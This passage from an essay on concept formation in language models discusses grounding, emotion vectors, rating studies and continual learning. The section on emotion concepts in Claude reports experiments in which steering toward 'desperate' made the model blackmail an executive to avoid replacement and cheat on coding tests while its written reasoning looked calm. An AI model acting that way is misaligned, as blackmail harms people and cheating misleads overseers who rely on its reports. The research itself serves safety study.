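The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion links goals and bodily needs. On this theory, the brain's most basic job is to keep the body supplied with energy, water and other necessities, and it uses concepts from past experience to interpret signals from the body. The same racing heart might be fear before an exam and excitement before a party. Barrett also argues that the instances of an emotion share no single bodily pattern. An angry person may shout, cry or go quiet. These cases share a purpose, such as removing an obstacle, so ANGER is more like a goal-based category, such as things to save from a fire, than like BIRD. A learner with no body to regulate would seem to have no use for such a concept.

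Words also matter in Barrett's theory, however. Cases of anger vary so much that children rely on hearing people use the word "angry" to learn which cases belong together. A language model's training text contains millions of uses of the word.

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about AI in *Generating meaning*. They start from active inference, a theory that an animal's brain predicts what it will sense and then either revises the prediction or acts to make it come true. For example, a lizard that expects to be warm but feels cold can move into the sun. Generative AI also learns to predict, but it is passive in that it doesn't have to control the consequences of its actions. Living things do, and they act in ways that "constantly put their best models to the test", which Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential to genuine understanding.

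The description fits pretraining well, because a model that reads "ice is slippery" can't step onto the ice to check. It fits current agents less well, because they run programs, see the errors and try again. Pezzulo and colleagues could reply that these agents don't act to stay alive. If understanding requires testing predictions by acting, software agents already do some of that. If the actions must also keep the agent alive, no machine without a metabolism could qualify, however well it used its concepts, and no experiment on its behaviour could settle whether it understands.

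*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests the more practical approach of comparing the concepts of learners with and without a connection to the physical world. If nobody can measure a difference, there is little reason to claim that the connection matters for this question.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Emotions are a good test case, because the theories give them a close link to the body. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported on 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and bodily sensations. The researchers then ran the stories through the model, averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards,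 and calculated a vector for each emotion $e$:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average for stories about that emotion and $\bar{h}$ is the average across all the emotions. Suppose there were only three emotions, with averages of (4, 1, 5) for "happy", (1, 4, 5) for "afraid" and (1, 1, 5) for "sad". The overall average would be (2, 2, 5), so the vector for "happy" would be (2, −1, 0). The third number, which might represent the text being a story, is the same for every emotion, so subtracting the overall average leaves 0. The researchers also removed the main directions in which the activations varied on emotionally neutral text.

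The vectors responded to what a situation meant, not only to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller and the researchers changed only the dose, the vector for "afraid" became more active as the dose became dangerous.

The arrangement of the vectors resembles what studies of people have found. "Fear" is close to "anxiety", and "joy" is close to "excitement". The direction in which the vectors varied most accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people find the emotions. The second direction accounted for 15 per cent and correlated at 0.66 with how intense people find them. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even a simple program working from emotion words might produce a similar layout.

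Steering provides better evidence about use. The researchers had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the vector for "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that would raise its chance of being chosen over an equally attractive activity from 50 to about 77 per cent. The vector for "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points.

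The researchers also tested Claude for misconduct. In one experiment, Claude played an email assistant that was about to be replaced by a newer system and learned from company emails that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the released one was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test. In other experiments, Claude had to write programs that could pass their tests only by cheating.

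| Behaviour | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailing the executive | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the list-adding task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating across seven such tasks, with stronger steering | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

Unpleasant emotions did not always lead to bad behaviour. The vectors for "happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less likely. Strong steering towards "angry" led Claude to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs, and steering away from them made it harsher. The effects didn't always show in the text. Steering towards desperation made Claude cheat more often on the list task, but its written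 reasoning could still look composed.

### Does a concept that guides behaviour need a body behind it?

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say the patterns don't show that Claude feels anything. They point out several differences from human emotion besides the lack of a body. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers also trained a probe to detect emotions that a character had but wasn't expressing. It worked on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. A model may not need a lasting emotional state, since it can use attention to look up earlier emotions when they become relevant.

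The results show that an emotion concept can affect what a system does even if the system has no body, which answers one version of the objection about needs. The vector for "desperate" becomes active when a user has received an eviction notice, when a program keeps failing its tests, and when Claude has used up much of its token allowance. It groups situations that have little in common on the surface, and it changes what Claude does in at least some of them.

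The results don't answer the objection that an emotion concept has to serve the needs of whoever has it. Claude uses the same vectors for itself, the user and fictional characters. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, compares the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character's head. An actor can play a desperate man without being desperate. But an actor doesn't normally carry out the character's actions in real life, while a model can actually send a blackmail email, so the missing need may matter very little for predicting what a model will do.

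Hunger would make a useful comparison with desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that models represent hunger too, although it seldom plays a part in the models' work as assistants. If HUNGER were as human-like in content and structure as DESPERATION, a concept could resemble ours without playing a role in the model's own behaviour.

### Sight, touch and movement

Grounded cognition is the view that concepts get their meaning from perception and action. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* lists the body, a person's situation, and regularities of the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity, as possible sources of that meaning. A model trained on text has no direct experience of any of these, so its sensory and motor concepts should be the least human-like.

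Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that used the reverse dictionary task, tested this in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* by comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), adds Google's PaLM and Gemini. People had rated the words on 18 scales. Seven covered qualities such as pleasantness and size, six covered how much people experience something through each sense, and five covered how much they experience it by moving each part of the body. The models got nearly the same instructions. Their responses kept including the objection that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience each thing.

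The table counts the cases in which a model's ratings were not detectably less similar to an individual person's than another person's were.

| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 was trained on pictures as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales closely linked to sight. In the 2023 version of the paper, GPT-4's ratings of how visual a word's meaning is had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. Gemini's advantage over PaLM followed the same pattern, but less closely. Xu, Peng and colleagues conclude that adding even one sense may make several kinds of concept more human-like. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways.

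Newer results make images look less important. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, which are themselves consistent enough to allow a correlation of about 0.87. On the five sensory scales, Qwen3 8B, which takes only text, had a correlation of 0.81, while a version of the same size that accepts images had 0.30. The two may differ in other aspects of their training, but text alone was evidently enough for good sensory ratings.

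On the single scale about self-motion, however, the models' correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.69, and larger models were not reliably better. Xu, Peng and colleagues had suggested two reasons why their own models were weak on movement. People may rarely describe movements in writing, or concepts of movement may depend more heavily on having a body.

### What comes to mind first

Unlike rating tasks, the main experiments in *The Grounding Gap* did not specify which aspect of a word to consider. Models read an abstract noun and listed four properties or situations that came to mind. For "sympathy", the instructions gave the example "hug, friends, joy, sun", which are respectively something physical, something social, an internal state and a loose association. Each model did this ten times for each of 293 nouns, and another model sorted the answers into those four kinds.

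| | Internal states and emotions | Word associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | about 0.97 with other people (estimated) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The correlation measures whether a model gives the same kinds of properties as people for the same words. A model that mentioned feelings as often as people do, but for THEORY instead of GRIEF, would score badly. The highest score among the 21 models was 0.38, from Llama 3.1 70B. The original participants judged German words, and the models got English translations, which may have lowered the scores a little. But a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result, 0.37 compared with 0.92 between people.

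Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts. The models did better on concrete words, at 0.36 to 0.53, but people reached 0.92 there too, so models also differ from people in what they mention about ordinary objects.

Lack of knowledge explains little of this. On 93 words that appeared in both kinds of task, the models reached 78 per cent of the highest possible agreement when they rated the words and 32 per cent when they listed properties. They can rate a word as related to emotion yet leave emotion out when listing its properties. Asking for more properties didn't close the gap. Asking the models to recall moments when they had "personally experienced" the thing made the responses of all three models in the table less like people's.

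### Memory, motivation or missing senses?

Memory is a poor explanation for the ratings. A model that lacked the right kind of memory should do badly on all the scales, but these models do well on emotions and social life and badly on movement. Memory is a more plausible explanation for the lists, because people may think of events in their lives and then name what they felt. A patient with developmental amnesia listed fewer properties of a thing's surroundings than other people did. Researchers could give the 293 nouns to such patients. If the patients also left out feelings, that would suggest that people use episodic memory to list them.

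The explanation that models lack senses fits the results on movement best. It fits the sensory ratings less well now that a text-only model can do so well on them. Further training can also improve a model's ratings without giving it any new sense. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. The correlation between how the model and people arranged a separate set of words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, and even raised the correlation for arranging words by movement from 0.11 to 0.35.

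Perhaps the model already had much of this knowledge and learned to report it. It may also have learned something narrower about how people fill in rating scales. When Wu and colleagues used the sensory data in a question-and-answer format instead, the model's ratings improved only slightly. A person who came to understand how lemons smell would presumably show it in both formats.

Motivation could explain why people mention feelings so often, since feelings matter to them. Developers mostly train assistants to be informative, which might push feelings further down the list. The evidence partly supports this. With the same prompt, Qwen3 8B's correlation with people fell from 0.45 before assistant training to 0.36 after it, and the model mentioned internal states less often. But even the earlier version gave far too many word associations, so assistant training can't be the whole explanation.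 Whatever the cause, the lists show that models use their concepts differently from people, while the ratings suggest that the content of those concepts is much closer to ours.

### Priorities inherited from language

Defenders of language models can reply that a model doesn't need human priorities of its own, because language already reflects them. A weed, for example, is a plant that grows where somebody doesn't want it, and a model that learns the word gets the category without sharing the gardener's goal. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise the same possibility for the senses. They point out that if language already encodes rich sensory information, the boundary between learning from words and learning from experience blurs. Claude's emotion vectors are a good example of what a model can inherit from language, since they seem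 to come mostly from pretraining on text that people wrote.

This reply works well for categories that people have already made and written about, but less well for what they leave out, as the results on movement suggest. It also doesn't explain how a model would detect that an inherited category no longer fits. Suppose a new mould makes a common garden plant irritate the skin. A gardener who gets a rash soon forms a new category, plants to handle with gloves, while a model has to wait until a gardener describes the rash. Reinforcement learning could teach the model the same lesson directly, but only if the developers had already thought to penalise touching the plant.

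Inherited priorities can also be a poor fit for the learner. Desperation may help a person in danger take a life-saving risk. Claude learned the concept from people in that position, though it had no body to protect. When researchers strengthened the concept in Claude, the model became more than three times as likely to resort to blackmail.

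## Can a trained model form a new concept?

The gardener with the rash formed a category that nobody had written about. To do the same, a transformer would have to use either its context window, with its weights fixed, or a later change to its weights. Learning a new word is not enough, because the word may name a concept the model already has, as when it learns "blomwich" as another name for a chair.

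### Byrnes's argument about continual learning

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a context window cannot replace continual learning, in which a system gains lasting new knowledge while it is in use. Continual learning includes how AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, improved by playing against itself. It started with random weights, built each stage of its skill on the one before, and worked out strategies that nobody had shown it. People change in a similar way over 20 years in a career, and Byrnes points out that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. He thinks people who work on language models often treat continual learning as only a problem of losing track of information, which longer windows or better notes could solve.

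Suppose someone writes a huge textbook on a science unlike anything in a language model's training data, and puts it in the model's context window without changing the weights. Byrnes is confident that the model could not understand, criticise and extend the science.

Byrnes uses a simple case to question whether a model trained to predict what people write also learns to imitate how people learn. A program called a deep Q network learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million steps. A transformer trains on the whole process and learns to predict each move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it choose the moves. To keep improving as the Q network would, the transformer would have to work out, using only its activations, what millions of weight updates would do to a different network.

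An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could find the Q network's program among all possible programs and run it. But a transformer can only use computations that its layers can perform, and Byrnes thinks written reasoning doesn't change this. The only practical way to find out what the Q network's updates would do is to carry them out, and a system that does so is itself learning rather than imitating a learner.

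Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. A future model might therefore reproduce what a group of geniuses would think of in a minute, but not the new sciences they would create if sealed in a building for a century. Byrnes does not conclude that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence.

One critic replied to Byrnes by describing an agent that records what it learns in a database, which could eventually hold a thousand textbooks' worth of new knowledge. Byrnes did not count this as real continual learning, and the critic objected that he had narrowed the term without justification. Another critic pointed to new methods that turn a document into a change in the weights almost instantly. When Byrnes rejected those too, the critic suggested that the real disagreement was about whether models understand anything; if they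 do, continual learning only has to add new knowledge without damaging the old. A third critic proposed that a model could learn what it can in its context window, use that to write new training data, train on the data, and repeat. Byrnes replied that such a system might work, but that its learning would come from the training program and not from imitation.

The argument about imitation is convincing for a long process of learning. But a learner does not always need millions of updates to acquire one concept, and two learners can reach the same concept in different ways. A current model can use DONKER after reading one description of an underwater building. The textbook is harder because each concept in it depends on earlier ones. Byrnes's claim about that case is an untested prediction. Researchers could test it with a model like the one Levine and colleagues trained on text from before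 1931. They could put a textbook on a science developed after that date in the model's context window and give it the exercises, though a fair test would need a larger model.

### Learning a hidden map from a list of words

A small experiment comes close to testing whether a frozen model can learn a new structure. In 2025 Core Francisco Park and colleagues arranged unrelated words on a grid. They gave the model only a random walk, a list in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. Suppose the top row is "apple, chair, river", the middle row "sock, city, milk" and the bottom row "wing, lamp, stone". One walk would be "apple sock city chair river milk city lamp". After enough steps, the model's activations for the words reflected their places on the grid as well as their ordinary meanings.

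Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated this with four open models. They used grids of 16 and 25 words, as well as lines of the same lengths. One of their measures was the Dirichlet energy, which falls as the activations for neighbouring words become more alike:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

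Here $h_i$ is the model's average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose four words form a line in the order "apple, chair, river, boat", and the model represents each with a single number. If the numbers are 0, 3, 1 and 2, the squared differences between neighbours are 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14. The squared differences between all six pairs add up to 20, so the energy is 14/20, or 0.7. If the numbers change to 0, 1, 2 and 3, the energy falls to 3/20, or 0.15.

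The researchers then tested whether the models could use the map. A model that only had to continue the walk reliably chose a neighbour of the last word. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to reply with the next word, it often failed, although only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the reply. The activations reflected the map equally well in both cases.

In a harder test, which added a rule, the model saw up to ten pairs of words after the walk, such as "apple, wing" and "chair, lamp", in which the second word was two steps below the first. It was then given the first word of a new pair, here "river", and had to supply the second, "stone". Choosing one of the 16 words at random would be right about 6 per cent of the time. For a rule of one step down, a model could do better by choosing any word that had appeared next to the given one, which would be right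 33 per cent of the time on the 16-word grid and 53 per cent on the 16-word line.

| What the model saw | Open models | Commercial models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk or neighbouring pairs from a line | Poor | Better, especially for rules of one or two steps |
| Walk over a grid | At best about 40% | Very poor |
| Grid described outright | Over 75% for some models on the smaller grid | Close to perfect (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) |

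The models did much better when the prompt listed each word's position, so they could evidently learn the rule from the examples but had trouble using a map they had inferred themselves. In the open models, a word's activations also reflected the map less faithfully in the example pairs than in the walk. Neither longer walks nor examples of the whole task helped. The commercial models, which included GPT-5, could all reason in writing before they answered. They did better when told the size of the grid and the nature of the rule, but they still made mistakes.

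Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely "inert", meaning that the model has them but cannot use them. This conclusion is slightly too strong for the smaller grid, because an accuracy of 40 per cent is hardly better than guessing for the one-step rule but far better than guessing for the two-step rule.

The researchers also did not give the task to people, who might need pen and paper to discover a grid in a list of several hundred words. The results show a clear limit on how these models use new structures, but not that people would do better. They are also less directly relevant to Byrnes's textbook than they might seem, because a textbook normally explains its concepts outright, and the models did best when given such explanations.

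### Applying a rule without being able to state it

Models can also apply a new category to some extent without being able to define it. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four open models 100 or 200 labelled examples, each with seven or eight attributes at a low, medium or high level. A hidden rule determined the labels. In a version about plants, the category might include any plant that is tall and needs little or moderate water. Some rules required every condition to hold, others any one of them, and others at least a certain number. The researchers made sure the examples were enough to identify the rule.

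The models labelled new cases correctly 67 to 83 per cent of the time. The rules they stated when asked were right for only 50 to 63 per cent of the same cases, and guessing would be right for 50 per cent. The models never identified exactly the right attributes, and usually listed nearly every attribute as relevant.

People can recognise birds without being able to define BIRD, so a learner may have a concept it cannot define. But these categories have exact definitions, and someone who had grasped one would label nearly every new case correctly. The models may have labelled new cases by their rough resemblance to the examples, as exemplar theory would suggest.

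The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state rules and label cases, using only rules that required at least a certain number of conditions.

| Kind of rule | Rule correct, before training | Rule correct, after | New cases correct, before | New cases correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a certain number of conditions | 0% | 97% | 64% | 98% |
| Every condition | 0% | 94% | 72% | 97% |
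| Any condition | 0% | 98% | 66% | 99% |

The model had no training on the last two kinds, so it had learned a fairly general way of finding rules. Its weights stayed fixed after training, and it worked out each new rule from the examples in its context window. This counts against the claim that a transformer with fixed weights cannot form any new concept. But the researchers supplied all the attributes and told the model how the conditions combined, so it only had to find the right combination. Forming a concept is harder when the learner must also notice an attribute nobody has named, as the first person to distinguish mass from weight did.

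### Teaching a frozen model a new word

People often coin a word when they need to talk about a new concept. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. Each training prompt contained a question and a request for an answer of the kind named by the new word. The training responses all shared a property, such as being one sentence long, flattering the user or being wrong.

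The researchers measured how far the word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with new word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of training examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of this gap, which corresponds to answers of about two sentences. Across seven such properties, it closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap.

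Gemma could also describe some of the words, although no training example explained them. It defined the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested such descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the word. When they used summaries of Gemma's answers to a set of questions about each word, the summaries closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words themselves.

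Single-word synonyms did much worse. For the word that meant a one-sentence answer, Gemma gave "lack", which English speakers would not expect to have that meaning. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4.

The rest of the network stayed fixed, so the new word could only use what the network could already do. Gemma presumably had concepts of flattery and brevity beforehand, so most of these experiments gave it new names for old concepts. The best candidate for a new concept was a word for answers that Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, a property English has no word for. After training, 67 per cent of Gemma's answers had this property when the prompt used the word, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt gave five examples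 instead. Most of the answers were also short, so the word may partly have meant "brief". But when the prompt also asked for plenty of numbers, few answers were short and 24 per cent still had the property, compared with 11 per cent for the prompts with examples.

### Naming objects that nobody has seen before

New objects allow a more direct comparison with people. For *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) created pictures of 90 objects and gave each an invented name. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich". Another 30 combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, and the last 30 resembled nothing that exists. The researchers then altered each picture in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts, bending the shape or changing the texture.

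In one test, five models saw an object with its new name among other captioned pictures, then had to name an altered version of it. They used the new names most often for entirely new objects and least often for familiar ones. Children similarly resist a second name for something they can already name.

In another test, the models and 30 people saw an object and an altered version of it, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. People and models generally lowered their ratings most when an object gained or lost parts or changed shape, and much less when its texture changed. But the models gave altered objects much higher ratings than people did. After ten steps of removing parts or bending the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were between 4 and 6.

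Some of this difference may come from a tendency to agree. Given pairs of completely different objects, one of the models still agreed about 30 per cent of the time that both could have the same name. Its ratings are therefore a poor guide to the boundaries of its concepts.

By the last step, people also rated altered versions of new objects about two points lower than altered versions of familiar ones, while the models rated both similarly. Tür and colleagues connect this with the idea that people think a familiar kind of thing has an underlying nature that doesn't change with its appearance, as in Keil's experiment with the altered raccoon. People have little besides appearance to judge a new object by. If this is right, the models' new concepts covered many of the same cases as people's but lacked the theory people use to judge which changes matter.

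### Adding concepts through further training

Developers can also continue training a model on new material, which changes its weights. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of 1,000 real concepts, such as DOG and LOVE, with invented ones. Models of up to 8 billion parameters then learned facts about the renamed concepts, for example that a dog can run. A second round of training on invented biographies made them forget some of what they had learned.

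The concepts that a model learned most strongly also tended to be the ones it forgot most. Similar concepts interfered with one another. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept alongside the 100 most similar ones, it gave the right completions an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.76 alongside the 100 least similar ones. Three newer models showed the same pattern. The theory of complementary learning systems would predict this interference in a network that uses overlapping codes. Models also learned synonyms and antonyms better if they had first learned which concepts were kinds of other concepts.

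Repeating old material, as the hippocampus is thought to do for the cortex, reduced forgetting. In a test with recent real-world facts, GPT-2 Large answered 2 per cent of questions correctly after further training on the biographies. When the researchers mixed in a random tenth of the earlier material, it answered 61 per cent correctly. This rose to 69 per cent when they instead examined the network connections most important for each concept and repeated the concepts that seemed most likely to be forgotten.

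These experiments show how a model gains and loses knowledge attached to a new name, but they are weak evidence that it forms new concepts. Something that barks, has four legs and likes to chase cats is a dog whatever its name, so a model could succeed by linking the new name to its existing concept DOG. Yao and colleagues tested only whether models could complete short statements, and they acknowledge that this leaves out broader abstraction. A better test would give an invented thing a combination of properties that no real thing has, then ask the model about consequences of that combination that the training text did not mention.

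In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose a network that keeps changing while in use. They compare current language models to people with amnesia like H.M.'s. Their design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at different regular intervals, so one block might update every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. The faster block adapts quickly but soon forgets, while the slower one keeps information longer and can pass some of it back to the faster one.

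To test this, the researchers had models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English, one after the other. An ordinary model that relied on its context window did well with one language at a time, but lost most of what it had learned when it had to learn both. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned both and almost matched the ordinary model's results on each language separately. This is good evidence that updating weights at several rates can reduce forgetting, but weaker evidence of concept formation, because a translator can often match a foreign word to a concept it already has.

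### Turning a document into a change in the weights

Doc-to-LoRA is one of the methods that critics put to Byrnes. Training a model on every new document is slow, so Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to read a document and produce the change in the weights directly. The change has the form

$$W' = W + \alpha B A$$

where $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. With eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, the change needs only 32,000. Engineers call such a compact change a LoRA adapter.

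The second network learns to produce changes that make the model answer as if it had the document in its context window:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\;\big\|\;p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the document, $x$ is a question and $y$ is an answer. The original weights are $\theta$, and $H_\phi(c)$ is the change the second network produces. KL measures how much the two sets of predictions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

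The method takes less than a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for the usual way of training on a document. On a standard set of reading questions, the changed model's score was about 82 per cent of the original model's score with the text in its window. It could also retrieve a number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens, about five times as long as its context window. In another test, the second network worked from the activations of a model that could process images. A text-only model then identified which of ten kinds of object was in a picture 75 per cent of the time, although neither it nor the second network had been trained on images.

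The method seems to preserve what a model gets from reading without adding to it, because the changed model learns to match the answers that the original gives with the document in view. If the original misunderstands a concept in the document, the changed model will tend to learn the same misunderstanding. The picture test has a similar limit, because the model already knew about churches, parachutes and the other objects. The method could still help with Byrnes's textbook if a model stored each chapter in its weights before reading the next, since it would then read each chapter with weights changed by the earlier ones. Charakorn and colleagues did not test this.

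Later work has extended the method without settling the question about concepts. Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, applied the idea to a model with 284 billion parameters. With an adapter made from a document it had not seen, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent without the adapter. They trained their network on the documents' own text instead of another model's answers, so the original model's understanding does not limit it in the same way. But predicting a document's text tests memory for its wording, and a reader can remember a sentence without understanding it. Devine and colleagues also mention LatentSkill, a system in which changing the weights with adapters made from instruction files worked better than putting the same files in the context window.

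A concept usually draws on many experiences, so a system also has to combine what it learned from different documents. *Doc-to-Atom* (2026) reports that methods producing a single adapter recall long documents less well and can interfere with answers to unrelated questions. *Latent Merger* (2026) proposes a way to merge adapters from separate documents into a single adapter of limited size. The important test for concept formation would be whether a merged adapter captures something that several documents have in common but none states.

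### Did AI proofs introduce new concepts?

Mathematics is a good place to look for new concepts because mathematicians write down their definitions and can check proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem.

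The second problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space has a nontrivial invariant subspace. In three dimensions, for example, a rotation about a vertical axis turns every horizontal arrow from the centre into another horizontal arrow, so the horizontal plane is an invariant subspace. Claude's paper constructs an operator on an infinite-dimensional space of this kind that has no nontrivial invariant subspace.

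Like Claude's solution to Knuth's problem, these solutions cannot have been in the training data. But the proofs are weaker evidence of new concepts, because people had already posed both problems and defined the terms. Mathematicians had the concept of an operator without a nontrivial invariant subspace long before Claude's paper, and Per Enflo and Charles Read had found examples on other kinds of space. Claude found a new example of an existing concept, which can take great ingenuity but does not by itself require a new concept.

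A proof can also introduce new concepts. Évariste Galois used groups of permutations to study which equations have solutions of a certain form, and mathematicians later used groups to describe many other symmetries, including those of crystals. A definition in an AI proof would likewise count as a new concept if it applied beyond the case the model introduced it for and helped prove other results.

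Researchers could check this, since both proofs also exist in a form that a computer can verify. They could list the definitions in these proofs that do not appear in earlier mathematics and see whether later proofs use them. Reuse would be strong evidence that a model had formed a useful new concept. No reuse after a few weeks or months would mean little, because mathematicians can take years to recognise that an idea is useful elsewhere.

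It would also matter whether the model's weights changed during the search. If they stayed fixed, then the model formed the concept using only its activations and what it wrote down. That would be a much more demanding example than DONKER, and it would weaken Byrnes's claim about the textbook if later steps in the proof built on the new concept. If developers trained the model further during the search, the result would fit Byrnes's view that real learning requires changes to the weights.

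Even a proof full of new definitions would differ from the work of the geniuses in the sealed building, who would have to decide for themselves which questions were worth asking. Mathematicians often form concepts while deciding what to ask, before they have a conjecture to prove. A closer test would give models a body of mathematics but no open problems, and see whether they propose definitions that mathematicians go on to use.
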